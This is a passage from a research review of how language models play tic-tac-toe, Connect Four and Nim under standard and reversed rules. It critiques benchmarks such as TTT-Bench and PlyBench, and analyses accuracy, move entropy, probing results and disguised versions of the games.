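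Other researchers have tried to use a model's written reasoning to tell whether it understood a changed condition, separately from whether it followed it. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer worked. A second model judged from the first 15 paragraphs of each solution whether the solver had understood the altered condition. The researchers calculated accuracy using only the solutions that passed this check.

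On altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the reasoning model QwQ-32B took in the condition 82% of the time, compared with 76% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model from the same family. When they took in the condition, QwQ-32B answered correctly 49% of the time and the ordinary model 59%. The margins of error overlap, so the difference between the models is uncertain. But both often failed after apparently understanding the condition, which an accuracy score alone would not have shown.

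**Failing to look ahead.** A model may accept the misère rule but be unable to work out which move avoids a loss. The second board helps to detect this. Such a model will still avoid top right, because completing its own row there loses at once, and its mistakes will come from choosing wrongly between middle right and bottom middle. If a model does play top right, an inability to look ahead does not explain the move.

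The tester can also use positions near the end of the game, like the first board, where the losing line appears immediately. If the model still makes standard-rule errors there, a lack of calculation probably isn't the cause.

For longer calculations, the tester needs standard-rule positions of similar difficulty. Wu and colleagues make the general point that worse performance under changed conditions shows overfitting to the usual version only if the two versions are about equally hard. The same board may not be equally hard under both rules. On the second board, the standard move wins immediately, but finding the misère move requires working out O's reply and X's next move. A fairer comparison would be a standard-rule position in which X has no immediate win and has to find a move that creates two threats. If the model solves such positions well but fails on the misère board, the depth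 of the calculation probably isn't the cause.

A model may understand the changed rule and be able to calculate moves, but still reproduce a strategy it associates with the familiar game. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in logic puzzles by turning 25 well-known puzzles into 149 variants with different answers. The eleven models they tested were nearly perfect on the originals, but often gave the well-known solution to variants it did not fit.

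Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, tested language models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose to cooperate or defect each round. Ong swapped the consequences of the two actions, so that "cooperate" did what "defect" normally does. A model that chose according to the consequences should have changed its first move. GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, both released in 2024, opened with "cooperate" in every run, with or without written reasoning. In the reasoning Ong quotes, both models recommended the well-known strategy of starting with cooperation.

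When Ong called the actions X and Y and replaced prison terms with lost dollars, the models changed their first move in 70% to 100% of the runs with swapped consequences. Each percentage comes from only 20 runs. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has no opening move that is best against every opponent, so Ong could test whether a model was consistent but not whether its move was correct. A tester can check both with a diagnostic position in a solved game.

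Neutral words serve the same purpose in tic-tac-toe. Alam's invented tags for the winner and loser removed most of the difference between the two rules. Rada and Lisý's number game goes further by disguising the whole game. In its misère form, three numbers that sum to 15 lose instead of winning. On the first board above, O holds 1, 2 and 7 and has to choose between 4 and 6. Taking 6 loses, because 2 + 7 + 6 = 15, while taking 4 draws. A model that chooses 4 here but the losing top-right square on the grid is probably reacting to the familiar look of tic-tac-toe. If it fails in both versions, the cause remains unclear, since the model may have recognised the game or found the numbers difficult. Rada and Lisý's disguises left performance in the standard game largely unchanged.

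A model may assume that the user made a mistake, which Jang and colleagues call "input distrust". In one of their examples, the prompt said that a puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (the well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs). A model treated the statement as a typo and solved the familiar puzzle anyway. In misère tic-tac-toe, a model might likewise decide that "loses" should have been "wins". It would still restate the rule and read the board correctly, so controls that test those abilities would not expose the problem.

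The tester can add a sentence saying that the reversal is deliberate. If the standard-rule errors then disappear, the model plausibly took the reversed rule for a mistake, but it may also have overlooked the rule until the extra sentence drew attention to it. A disguised version of the game helps because it gives the model no familiar rule to restore, unless the model recognises the original game. If the model writes out its reasoning instead of answering directly, the tester can also look for remarks about a typing error.

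Classifying written reasoning is less reliable than classifying moves. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had GPT-4o label the errors in individual reasoning steps, and its labels matched human annotators' labels only 71% of the time. A solver can classify every legal move exactly, so written reasoning is most useful for explaining an error the solver has already identified.

### Larger boards, new layouts and win rates

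If the board is larger but the winning rule is unchanged, no position can show which goal a model is pursuing. A line of three still wins, so the stated goal and the familiar goal are the same. A model may play poorly because the larger board requires more calculation or because its strategy works only on the smaller board, but neither shows that it was pursuing a different goal.

Evidence from chess suggests that unfamiliar positions alone can make a model play worse. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) kept the rules and the aim unchanged and varied only how familiar the positions were. They tested five models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, on 500 positions that are common in expert games, 500 that arose from random legal moves, and 500 with pieces scattered over the board. With little or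 no reasoning, the models played worse as the positions became less familiar, and on the scattered positions they played no better than random legal moves. They also proposed many more illegal moves. The same decline on a larger tic-tac-toe board would therefore not be enough to show that a model had ignored the goal.

Changing the line length needed to win changes the player's goal. If four in a row wins on a 4 by 4 board, a tester can look for positions where the best moves for making three in a row are all wrong under the new rule. A new Sokoban layout keeps the same goal, so a model that repeats an old solution may still be trying to solve the puzzle. To test whether a model ignores a new goal in Sokoban, the tester would have to change the goal itself, for example by asking the player to keep every box off the goal squares.

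A win rate doesn't show which goal a model is pursuing, even when the rule has changed. On the second board, both top right and middle right lose the misère game against a perfect opponent. Top right is a standard-rule error and middle right may be a failure to look ahead, but each counts as one loss in the win rate. Against a weak opponent, the error may not even count as a loss, because the opponent may complete a losing line before the model does.

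The opponent also affects how often a game reaches a diagnostic position. Two models with the same tendency to complete lines could have different win rates because one faced more boards where that tendency mattered. Once a model is in a lost position, every move is optimal because none can make the result worse, so its later moves show nothing about its goal. A tester who uses whole games can avoid these problems by saving every position and classifying only the moves made in diagnostic ones.

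## Choosing the best move on a given board

On an unfinished board, a model has to look ahead as well as apply the winning rule. *TTT-Bench*, which researchers at the chip maker AMD published in November 2025, tests this with 412 questions. Each question explains the rules of a game, lists the moves so far and asks where one of the players, Alice or Bob, should play next. There are about a hundred questions on each of four games:

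- **Ordinary tic-tac-toe.**
- **Two joined grids.** Two 3 by 3 grids share a column, which makes 15 cells. Three in a row on either grid wins.
- **Two joined cubes.** Two cubes share a face, which makes 12 corners. A player wins by holding four corners that lie in one plane of either cube.
- **Squares.** The board has 5 by 5 points. A player wins with four stones that form a small square, either upright or tilted.

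The researchers designed the last three games so that models would not have seen them in training. In the cubes and squares games, a row is worth nothing by itself.

### Generating questions and correct moves

A program lists the positions that can arise after a fixed number of moves, four or five in ordinary tic-tac-toe and between five and seven in the other games. It discards finished games and positions in which the player who has just moved already has two ways to win. For each remaining position, it looks for the correct answer in three steps:

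1. If the player can win immediately, the winning moves are correct.
2. If not, and the opponent is threatening to win, the blocking move is correct.
3. If neither player can win immediately, the correct moves are those that create a double threat, meaning two ways to win on the next turn. The opponent can block only one.

The benchmark excludes positions with no such move. Every move the program accepts is optimal, but unlike minimax, it does not calculate the value of the other moves, so it can reject a move that wins more slowly. One of the benchmark's examples, an ordinary tic-tac-toe position with X to move, shows this.

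```
X O O
. . .
. X .
```

The accepted answers are the two bottom corners, each of which creates a double threat. But X can also win by playing middle left, which threatens to complete the left-hand column. O has to block at bottom left, which threatens the diagonal through the centre. X then blocks in the centre, creating threats at middle right and bottom right. The benchmark would mark middle left as a mistake, although it preserves the win.

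### A squares question in full

The same problem affects a squares question that *TTT-Bench* uses to illustrate a wrong answer. Alice's stones are white, Bob's are black, the letters mark free points, and it is Bob's turn.

```
○ ○ ○ D ●
F G H ● J
K L M N ●
P Q R S T
U V ○ X Y
```

An upright square consists of four neighbouring points, such as F, G, K and L. A tilted square consists of the points directly above, below, left and right of a fifth point. For example, H, L, N and R form a tilted square around M.

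The accepted answer is J. A stone there threatens to complete a square at D with Bob's stones in the top two rows, and another at N with his stones in the second and third rows. Alice has no winning move and can block only one of these threats.

QwQ-32B chose G instead. It stated the winning rule correctly and explained that Alice's first two stones could become a square with F and G, so Bob should block. The benchmark counts this as an error, but G also wins by force:

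- If Alice replies anywhere except D, J or N, Bob plays J and has the same double threat as before.
- If she replies at D or J, Bob plays M, which threatens a tilted square at S. Alice blocks, and Bob plays H, which threatens both L and N.
- If she replies at N, Bob again plays M and Alice blocks at S. Bob then plays L, which threatens H. Alice blocks there, and Bob plays K, which threatens both F and Q.

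Alice never gets three corners of a square whose fourth corner is free, so she cannot win first. G is therefore an optimal move by the definition used for solved games. QwQ-32B probably didn't find this win, because its explanation mentions only the block. Its score on double threats may still understate how often it chose an optimal move. Nobody has published a full solution of the benchmark's questions, so it is unknown by how much.

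The wrong answer, G, is also not an attempt to make a row. It is not next to any of Bob's stones, and QwQ-32B treated Alice's three stones in the top row as parts of possible squares, not as a completed line. But this is only one example, and *TTT-Bench* does not record how many wrong moves extended a row, so its scores don't show whether models generally fell back on the goal of ordinary tic-tac-toe. *TTT-Bench* interprets selected examples as showing that the models tended to block a possible double threat by the opponent instead of creating one themselves.

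This also happened in ordinary tic-tac-toe, where the winning rule was familiar. In the next position it is O's turn.

```
X O X
X . .
O . .
```

Bottom middle wins because it creates threats at both the centre and bottom right. Most models chose the centre, which only draws. LIMO, an open model, chose the right move, but its explanation predicted a draw if X replied correctly. The benchmark gave the answer full credit, although the explanation missed the second threat.

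### Results by game and type of question

QwQ-32B scored highest of the 26 open models in ordinary tic-tac-toe. The table shows its accuracy, averaged over 16 answers to each question.

| Game | Free cells | Win now | Block | Double threat | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4–5 | 98.1% | 95.8% | 82.4% | 92.0% |
| Two joined grids | 8–9 | 96.1% | 95.6% | 51.4% | 78.1% |
| Two joined cubes | 5–7 | 63.1% | 72.3% | 49.5% | 60.1% |
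| Squares | 18–19 | 75.6% | 91.3% | 36.8% | 60.1% |

On the joined grids, where a line of three still wins, the model rarely missed a win or a block but found only about half of the double threats. In the squares game it found little more than a third of them. No open model exceeded 45% on those questions. Some of the difference between the games may come from the number of free cells, since a larger board offers more possible moves and more slow wins that the benchmark rejects. The difference therefore doesn't cleanly measure the effect of replacing rows with squares.

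QwQ-32B missed more than a third of the immediate wins in the cubes game, even though it has fewer free cells than the joined grids. The wording of the rule may be partly responsible. The prompt describes the faces of the cubes, then gives the winning rule as four stickers "on the same plane on either cube". This includes planes that cut diagonally through a cube, which the prompt does not mention.

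In the benchmark's example, Alice can win by completing one of these diagonal planes, while Bob threatens to complete a face. A model that counted only faces as wins would block Bob and get no credit, even though blocking would be correct under the rule it applied. A tester could prevent this misreading by listing all the winning sets in the prompt, as *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* later did.

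### Comparison with mathematics scores

*TTT-Bench* compares these results with the same models' scores on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME 2024 and the easier MATH 500. All the models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe the leading models of late 2026.

| Model | Ordinary | Joined grids | Joined cubes | Squares | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
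| QwQ-32B | 92.0% | 78.1% | 60.1% | 60.1% | 79.2% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.9% | 72.0% | 58.9% | 75.8% | 79.8% | 97.3% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 79.6% | 83.0% | 52.2% | 75.0% | 79.6% | 97.3% |
| EXAONE-Deep-7.8B | 86.6% | 67.9% | 53.0% | 64.6% | 69.0% | 94.5% |
| AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B | 67.4% | 44.9% | 43.9% | 48.7% | 69.2% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 22.9% | 10.1% | 18.2% | 3.5% | 27.5% | 82.6% |

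On average, the models scored 41 percentage points lower on the games than on MATH 500 and 5 points lower than on AIME. The researchers conclude that models with strong mathematical skills often fail at simple games. But percentages from different tests are hard to compare. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, when only one move is correct, random play finds it 20% to 25% of the time, whereas an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and almost impossible to guess. Scores also varied by game, and in ordinary tic-tac-toe the models scored almost 9 points higher than on AIME.

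Comparing models with similar mathematics scores avoids some of these difficulties. EXAONE-Deep-7.8B and AceMath-RL-Nemotron-7B did almost equally well on both mathematics tests, but EXAONE scored 19 points higher in ordinary tic-tac-toe and 23 points higher on the joined grids. The smallest model in the table solved most of the MATH 500 problems but did no better than chance in ordinary tic-tac-toe. A mathematics score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model of this generation chooses moves.

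*TTT-Bench* collected only one answer per question from DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, so their results are less precise than the others. With about a hundred questions per game, the margin of error is roughly 8 to 10 points either way. The two models' apparent lead over QwQ-32B in the squares game is larger than that, but their order on the joined cubes is uncertain.

Writing more did not reliably improve the models' scores. Their answers to the game questions were longer than their answers to MATH 500 problems and about as long as those to AIME problems, and they often repeated the same reasoning several times. Larger models tended to write less and score higher.

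### How reasoning narrows the range of moves

A board often has several optimal moves, and accuracy doesn't measure whether a model always chooses the same one or varies among them all. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, a study from July 2026, measured this variety in Qwen3-8B, an open model that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first.

The researchers used the four games from *TTT-Bench*, but under their squares rule, tilted squares of any size count. For each game they selected 200 boards, half of which they also used for training. The boards covered five situations: a chance to win, a need to block, a chance to create a double threat, a need to prevent one, and positions with no immediate tactic. The researchers left out boards on which every move was optimal and asked for eight answers on each of the others.

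They measured variety as entropy. If p(a) is the share of answers that choose move a, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

A model's entropy is 0 if it always gives the same move, 1 if it divides its answers evenly between two moves, and 2 if it divides them evenly among four.

The study compared direct answering with reasoning in the original model and in two fine-tuned versions, on old and new boards in each of the four games. Reasoning lowered the entropy in 21 of these 24 comparisons. In the other three, the model gave almost the same move every time, with or without reasoning.

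Reasoning raised accuracy substantially only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. In the other three games, it had little effect on accuracy or reduced it, so the drop in variety there probably didn't come simply from eliminating bad moves. The researchers suggest that the model begins with a slight preference for one move and that writing out reasons strengthens this preference, whether or not the move is good. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not test it.

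To separate necessary from unnecessary loss of variety, the study calculated the highest entropy possible at a given accuracy. On a board with n legal moves, k of them optimal, a player who chooses an optimal move with probability p has an entropy of at most

$$H_{\max} = h(p) + p\log_2 k + (1-p)\log_2(n-k)$$

where h(p) is the entropy of the choice between a good and a bad move. The player reaches this limit by spreading the good choices evenly over the optimal moves and the bad choices evenly over the rest. With six legal moves, two of them optimal, and an accuracy of 75%, the limit is 2.06 bits. A player with the same accuracy who only ever chose one particular good move and one particular bad move would have an entropy of 0.81 bits. The difference of 1.25 bits is variety lost without any gain in accuracy.

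Supervised fine-tuning on one optimal move per board made the model more accurate but pushed it far below this limit. Most of the variety disappeared in the early rounds of training, before accuracy was high. Training on all the optimal moves for each board preserved more variety and, when combined with reasoning, produced similar accuracy on the training boards.

In the study, each version also played 200 games against each of four programs: a random player, one that favors cells on many winning lines, one that looks one move ahead, and a minimax player. Reasoning again reduced variety more than it improved results. Fine-tuning on one optimal move per board made the model stronger, but it often still played far from perfectly.

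In tic-tac-toe, a prompt found by automated search raised the original model's rating, but the model still rated well below the player that looks one move ahead. Over 200 games against the program that counts winning lines, this prompt reduced the number of different games from 96 to 6.

The accuracy figures are less reliable for the squares game because the minimax player searches only four moves ahead there and then relies on a rule of thumb. That search is too short to find a win as slow as the one after G in the earlier example. This problem does not affect the entropy figures, which do not depend on knowing the best move.

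Low variety in a model's moves also matters when testing which goal it is pursuing. If the model gives nearly the same move every time, eight answers on one board provide little more information than one, so using more boards is better than asking about the same board repeatedly.

### Training small models on tic-tac-toe

A model might play poorly only because it has had too little practice. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three models on tic-tac-toe: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. All three are far smaller than the leading models of October 2026, when the study appeared.

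The training data came from all 5,478 boards that can arise in the game. A minimax program that favours faster wins labelled the best moves. The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning, but the models only repeated the prompt. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewarded each answer for its format, legality and choice of the best move. Researchers have applied similar training to Sokoban.

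The strongest model, the larger Qwen, began at 8% accuracy. After training, it chose a best move on 74% of test boards when the researchers split the boards randomly into training and test sets. But almost every test board then had a rotated or mirrored copy in the training set. When the researchers kept each board and its copies in the same set, accuracy was 71%. Some of the study's other evaluations give slightly different figures, up to 77%. The smaller Qwen reached about 42% and Llama 27%.

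These figures need to be compared with chance, as in the test for standard-rule errors. On boards with at most two legal moves, the larger Qwen was right 83.1% of the time, compared with 76.0% for a player choosing moves at random. On boards with at least five legal moves, it was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for random play. Corrected for chance, its scores are 30% on the nearly full boards and 40% on the emptier ones. The model had therefore learned something about choosing moves even when many were available, although its raw score was lower there.

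The trained model also scored nearly as well on new boards (71.9%) as on training boards (72.9%), even when rotated and mirrored copies of a board were kept in the same set. This suggests that it had not merely memorised boards. In complete games, the untrained model forfeited 121 of 160 by making illegal or unreadable moves, while the trained model forfeited none of 154. The trained model chose an optimal move 77% of the time in these games, but still lost 84 of them to stronger models.

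The model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt showed the board as a grid of characters instead of describing it in words. Replacing X and O with random symbols had a much smaller effect, reducing accuracy from 75.6% to 70.1% in one comparison.

Misreading the board may explain much of the fall. A version of the model trained only to make legal moves always made one when the board was described in words, but did so only 66% of the time when the board was drawn. A model that cannot tell which cells are free is unlikely to find the best one, even if it knows how to play.

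**Rotated and mirrored boards.** If one board is a rotation or mirror image of another, a player who understands the symmetry can choose the corresponding move on each. The trained model's moves corresponded on only 57% of such pairs, with almost the same rate for boards from the training set (56.7%) and new boards (57.7%). Some mismatches are harmless because a board may have several best moves. On pairs where each board has only one best move, perfect play would always match, but the model's moves matched on 60% to 63%.

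Nagar and Tan conclude that the model does not use symmetry. The evidence for that is weaker than it may seem, because a model that often makes mistakes will often choose moves that don't match on the two boards of a pair for that reason alone. With the random division of boards, the trained model found the best move on about 62% of test boards that had only one. If its successes on the two boards of a pair were unrelated, both moves would be correct for about 38% of pairs, and matching mistakes would raise the match rate by a few points. The moves matched in about 60% of pairs, well above that level, so the model was partly consistent, though far from treating the two boards as the same position.

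Nagar and Tan also showed the model boards that cannot arise in a real game, for example because one player has taken too many turns. The model still made ordinary moves in empty cells. They treat this only as an illustration, because they had never trained the model to point out impossible boards. A person asked for the next move might also give one without checking whether the position could arise.

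### Looking inside the trained model

Nagar and Tan then examined the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict facts about the board from these numbers. A probe scores 0.5 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it separates the cases perfectly.

| Information about the board | Before training | After training |
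|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stage of the game | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strategic situation, such as a forced win or a need to block | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Whether two boards are rotations or reflections of each other | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The model played far better after training, but the strategic situation was no easier to read from its activations. Training did change how prominent each kind of information was. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many simpler features, and mapped the boards by those features. Before training, the main division in the middle layers was between X's turn and O's turn. Afterwards, it was between early, middle and late stages of the game. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model made more use of information already visible in the prompt but did not learn new strategic concepts.

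A probe can find information that the model never uses, so they also changed the model's activations directly. They made 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves. While the model processed one board, they replaced some of its activations with those from the other. Replacements in layer 25 of 28 made the model choose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the replacement. Activations from an unrelated board transferred that board's move in only 12 cases, and replacements in layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. By layer 25 the activations therefore carried enough information about the board to determine the move, but the reorganised middle layers did not control it in the same way.

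The probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so they would miss a double threat that the model might work out while writing. In some written answers the model does look several moves ahead, though not reliably. In one, it planned to force a win from a position where its opponent already had two ways to win. The probes also tested only ideas that the researchers had chosen in advance. The lack of clearer strategic information before the answer begins therefore doesn't prove that the model never reasons about strategy. The results also may not hold for larger models or other kinds of training.

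### Good moves under a rule that never changes

One of Nagar and Tan's examples shows how little a correct move can reveal about the reasons for it. It is X's turn.

```
. O X
X . X
O . O
```

The trained model correctly chose the centre, which completes the middle row. But its explanation referred to the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which X cannot complete because O already holds the bottom-right corner.

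The same board is also a diagnostic position. Under the misère rule, X loses immediately by playing in the centre. Playing bottom middle also loses, because O replies at top left and X then has to complete the middle row. Playing top left leads to a draw if O replies in the centre, so it is X's only optimal move.

Nagar and Tan's results show that trained play can depend heavily on how a board is presented. But they never reversed the winning rule, so a model that always aims for three in a row would look the same in their experiment as one that follows the stated rule. Telling the two apart requires changing the rule after training, as Alam did with finished boards.

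## Playing whole games against perfect or strong opponents

In a whole game, a model's earlier moves determine which positions it faces later, and a single mistake can decide the result. Rada and Lisý studied whole-game play with PlyBench, a testing program they published in August 2026. The program gives a language model a written description of tic-tac-toe, Connect Four or Nim and prompts it for one move per turn. They tested nine models in three tiers of expected ability, using high reasoning effort wherever the provider offered that setting.

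The models faced up to three opponents:

- **A random player** chooses any legal move.
- **Monte Carlo tree search** estimates the value of each move by playing out many random continuations. It ran 1,000 simulations in tic-tac-toe and Nim and 5,000 in Connect Four, which makes it strong but not perfect.
- **A perfect player** uses minimax and picks at random among equally good moves, so a model doesn't meet the same game every time.

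In tic-tac-toe and Nim, each model played 100 games against each opponent and moved first in half of them. For games against the perfect player, Rada and Lisý calculated the share of the model's moves that were optimal, excluding positions where every legal move was optimal.

### Tic-tac-toe: every mistake costs the game

The table shows the results against the perfect player. A forfeit is an illegal or unreadable move, which ends the game.

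| Model | Tier | Optimal moves | 95% interval | Draws | Losses | Forfeits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Lower | 88.0% | 82.8–91.8% | 76 | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Lower | 90.1% | 85.3–93.5% | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Lower | 95.6% | 91.8–97.7% | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | Middle | 92.2% | 87.8–95.2% | 84 | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | Middle | 94.9% | 90.9–97.2% | 90 | 10 | 0 |
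| Gemini 3 Flash | Middle | 99.5% | 97.4–99.9% | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | Top | 95.7% | 92.0–97.7% | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Top | 98.1% | 95.2–99.3% | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Top | 100% | 98.3–100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Rada and Lisý call the top tier's play near-optimal. That description fits Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 better than it fits GLM-5.2, which lost nine games, the same number as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in the lower tier.

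The percentages of optimal moves look better than the game results because a model can make only one scored mistake per game. Tic-tac-toe is a draw with perfect play, and a perfect opponent never lets the model get ahead. A wrong move turns the draw into a loss, and later moves aren't scored because they are all equally bad. The width of the intervals implies about 200 scored moves per model, or two per game. GPT-5 nano's 22 losses and two forfeits account for its 12% of non-optimal moves.

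Even so, the models played much better than chance. When the perfect player moves first, it picks one of the nine cells at random. Only the centre reply to a corner opening preserves the draw, while half of the replies to a centre or edge opening do. A player who replied at random would therefore preserve the draw one time in three.

Playing against the weaker tree search didn't make the game easier for most models. GPT-OSS 120B did worse against it, with 23 forfeits instead of eight. Rada and Lisý suggest that the tree search's occasional mistakes led to positions that the model had rarely seen in training. Their explanation is plausible, but only one of the nine models showed such a clear difference.

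Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased a model's share of optimal moves by more than the difference between GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.4 at their tested settings. GPT-5 nano's share rose from 73.1% at low effort to 84.3% at medium and 88.0% at high, and GPT-5 mini's rose from 75.8% to 88.7% and 92.2%. High effort required five to seven times as much output as low effort.

Rada and Lisý also tried to improve GPT-5 nano's play without retraining it. After each game, the model reviewed its own moves, and after every 20 learning games it condensed the reviews into a short list of general rules, which later prompts included. After 100 learning games, it drew 86.8% of its games against the perfect player. A simpler version that remembered only past moves and their final results drew 81.8%. All the learning games used the standard winning rule. A memory that recommends completing lines would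 hurt the model's play in misère tic-tac-toe, so a tester who changed the rule would also have to clear the memory.

### Connect Four: no wins against tree search

Only the three top-tier models played Connect Four. Each won all ten games against the random player and none of its ten games against tree search.

| Model | Wins against random play | Wins against tree search | Model's moves per game against tree search |
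|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 13.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6.2 |

With only ten games per model, the 95% interval for each win rate runs from 0 to 28%. Treating the three models as one sample of 30 games would lower the upper limit to 11%, but the models' true win rates may differ.

Rada and Lisý did not score individual moves, because they thought the game tree was too large to compute optimal moves easily. But they could have checked every move in these 60 games with Pascal Pons's exact solver, which *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* used.

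Without such a check, it is hard to tell where the models went wrong. With perfect play, the game lasts 41 discs, but the models lost after about ten moves of their own on average. Rada and Lisý conclude that the failure begins in the opening. The short games show that the models soon faced threats they could not or did not stop, but they don't show which move lost the game. A model that moves first gives up its forced win if it plays its first disc outside the centre column. In the half of the games where it moves second, it starts in a losing position against perfect play, so it could lose without making a mistake.

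An earlier study, *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, March 2025), tested models such as o1, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and chess. None of the models won or drew a game of Connect Four against a solver, but between 70% and 87% of their moves were among the solver's three best.

These two results are compatible. When all seven columns are open, a random player chooses one of the three best moves 43% of the time. A top-three move can also worsen the result the player can force. On the empty board, the three best moves are the centre column, which wins, and the columns on either side of it, which only draw. A model can therefore score well on this measure and still lose the game through a single mistake.

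In tic-tac-toe against the solver, o1 drew 70% of its games, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each drew 60%, o3-mini 20%, DeepSeek-R1 10% and GPT-4o none. All the published rates are multiples of 10%, so each may be based on as few as ten games. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 100 draws in PlyBench suggest progress since then, although the two studies used different prompts. In Connect Four, no model beat the strong opponent, so neither study shows whether models have improved.

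Results against tree search also depend on how many simulations the search runs. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested the small open model Qwen2-7B-Instruct in six games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Nim. The model's average win rate, with a draw counted as half a win, fell from 35% to 5% as the number of simulations rose from 5 to 1,000. A win rate against tree search is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports the number of simulations.

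### Disguised tic-tac-toe

Rada and Lisý also tested whether models relied on the familiar appearance of tic-tac-toe. They used the number games with targets of 15 and 30, the river-crossing story, and a grid version that doesn't name the game and uses B and W instead of X and O.

The table gives the percentage of moves against the perfect player that were optimal. The figure in brackets is the percentage of reasoning summaries that named tic-tac-toe.

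| Model | Original | Renamed marks | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 87.1 (83) | 88.8 (93) | 78.5 (42) | 84.4 (48) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 88.7 (94) | 90.1 (95) | 77.9 (54) | 83.5 (74) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 95.0 (100) | 99.1 (92) | 99.1 (26) | 70.3 (19) |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 92.3 (36) | 96.7 (59) | 97.1 (58) | 95.3 (86) |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 95.6 (100) | 100 (100) | 98.6 (63) | 72.1 (44) |
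| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 100 (99) | 100 (83) | 99.5 (41) | 100 (76) |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 98.2 (42) | 100 (91) | 93.7 (28) | 95.9 (76) |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 97.1 (49) | 100 (58) | 99.5 (44) | 99.1 (71) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 (98) | 100 (99) | 100 (83) | 100 (98) |

Rada and Lisý conclude that the disguises left performance largely unchanged. This is true of the three top-tier models, as well as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, but the river story lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's score by 25 percentage points and Qwen 3.5's by 23. Because each mistake loses a game, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's score implies that it lost or forfeited nearly 60 of its 100 games, compared with nine on the ordinary grid.

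Every model played at least as well when choosing numbers that sum to 15 as when playing on the grid. Rada and Lisý attribute this to the magic square, a well-known puzzle that the models had probably seen. Adding three numbers may also be easier for a language model than finding lines on a board.

The models produced more text as the disguises became more elaborate. GPT-5.4 used about 810 tokens (word fragments) per move on the grid and 3,590 in the river story, while GLM-5.2 went from 3,770 to 13,870. A model that has to answer directly might play less well under the same disguises.

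Nagar and Tan trained a much smaller model, whose play varied more with how the game was presented and was worst when the prompt combined a drawn board with random symbols. PlyBench's models were larger and had not been trained specifically on one description of tic-tac-toe, so several differences could explain why their play varied less.

Rada and Lisý argue that recognising tic-tac-toe and remembering how to play it cannot fully explain why models played well when the game was disguised. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the game in 92% of its summaries when the target was 15 and in 26% when it was 30, but its accuracy was 99.1% both times.

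The naming rates are lower limits on how often models recognise a game, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it. GPT-5.4 named tic-tac-toe in just 49% of its summaries for the version that changes only the letters used as marks. A more direct test would compare the moves in answers that named the game with those in answers that did not, but Rada and Lisý report only the overall rates.

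### Why a disguise doesn't test the goal

A model that plays well in every disguised version of tic-tac-toe may still fail when the winning rule is reversed. If it recognises the number game as tic-tac-toe, it can place the numbers on the magic square, choose its usual move on the grid and translate the cell back into a number. This works because three in a row wins in all five versions.

If the rule changes so that holding three numbers that sum to 15 loses, the numbers still map onto a tic-tac-toe board, but the usual move may no longer work. PlyBench's tic-tac-toe results would look the same whether a model follows whatever rule it reads or always tries to complete a line.

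Under the reversed rule, recognising the game could even hurt a model's performance by cueing the wrong goal, as the words "winner" and "loser" seem to have done in Alam's experiments with finished boards. A tester could look for this effect in play by combining the reversed rule with PlyBench's disguises. If the effect exists, models should make more errors that follow the standard rule in answers that name tic-tac-toe than in answers that don't.

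### Nim: a reversed rule that models already know

PlyBench includes one game with a misère rule. In the appendix, Rada and Lisý explain that in their version of Nim, the player who takes the last stone loses. The game starts with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 stones, and the second player wins with perfect play.

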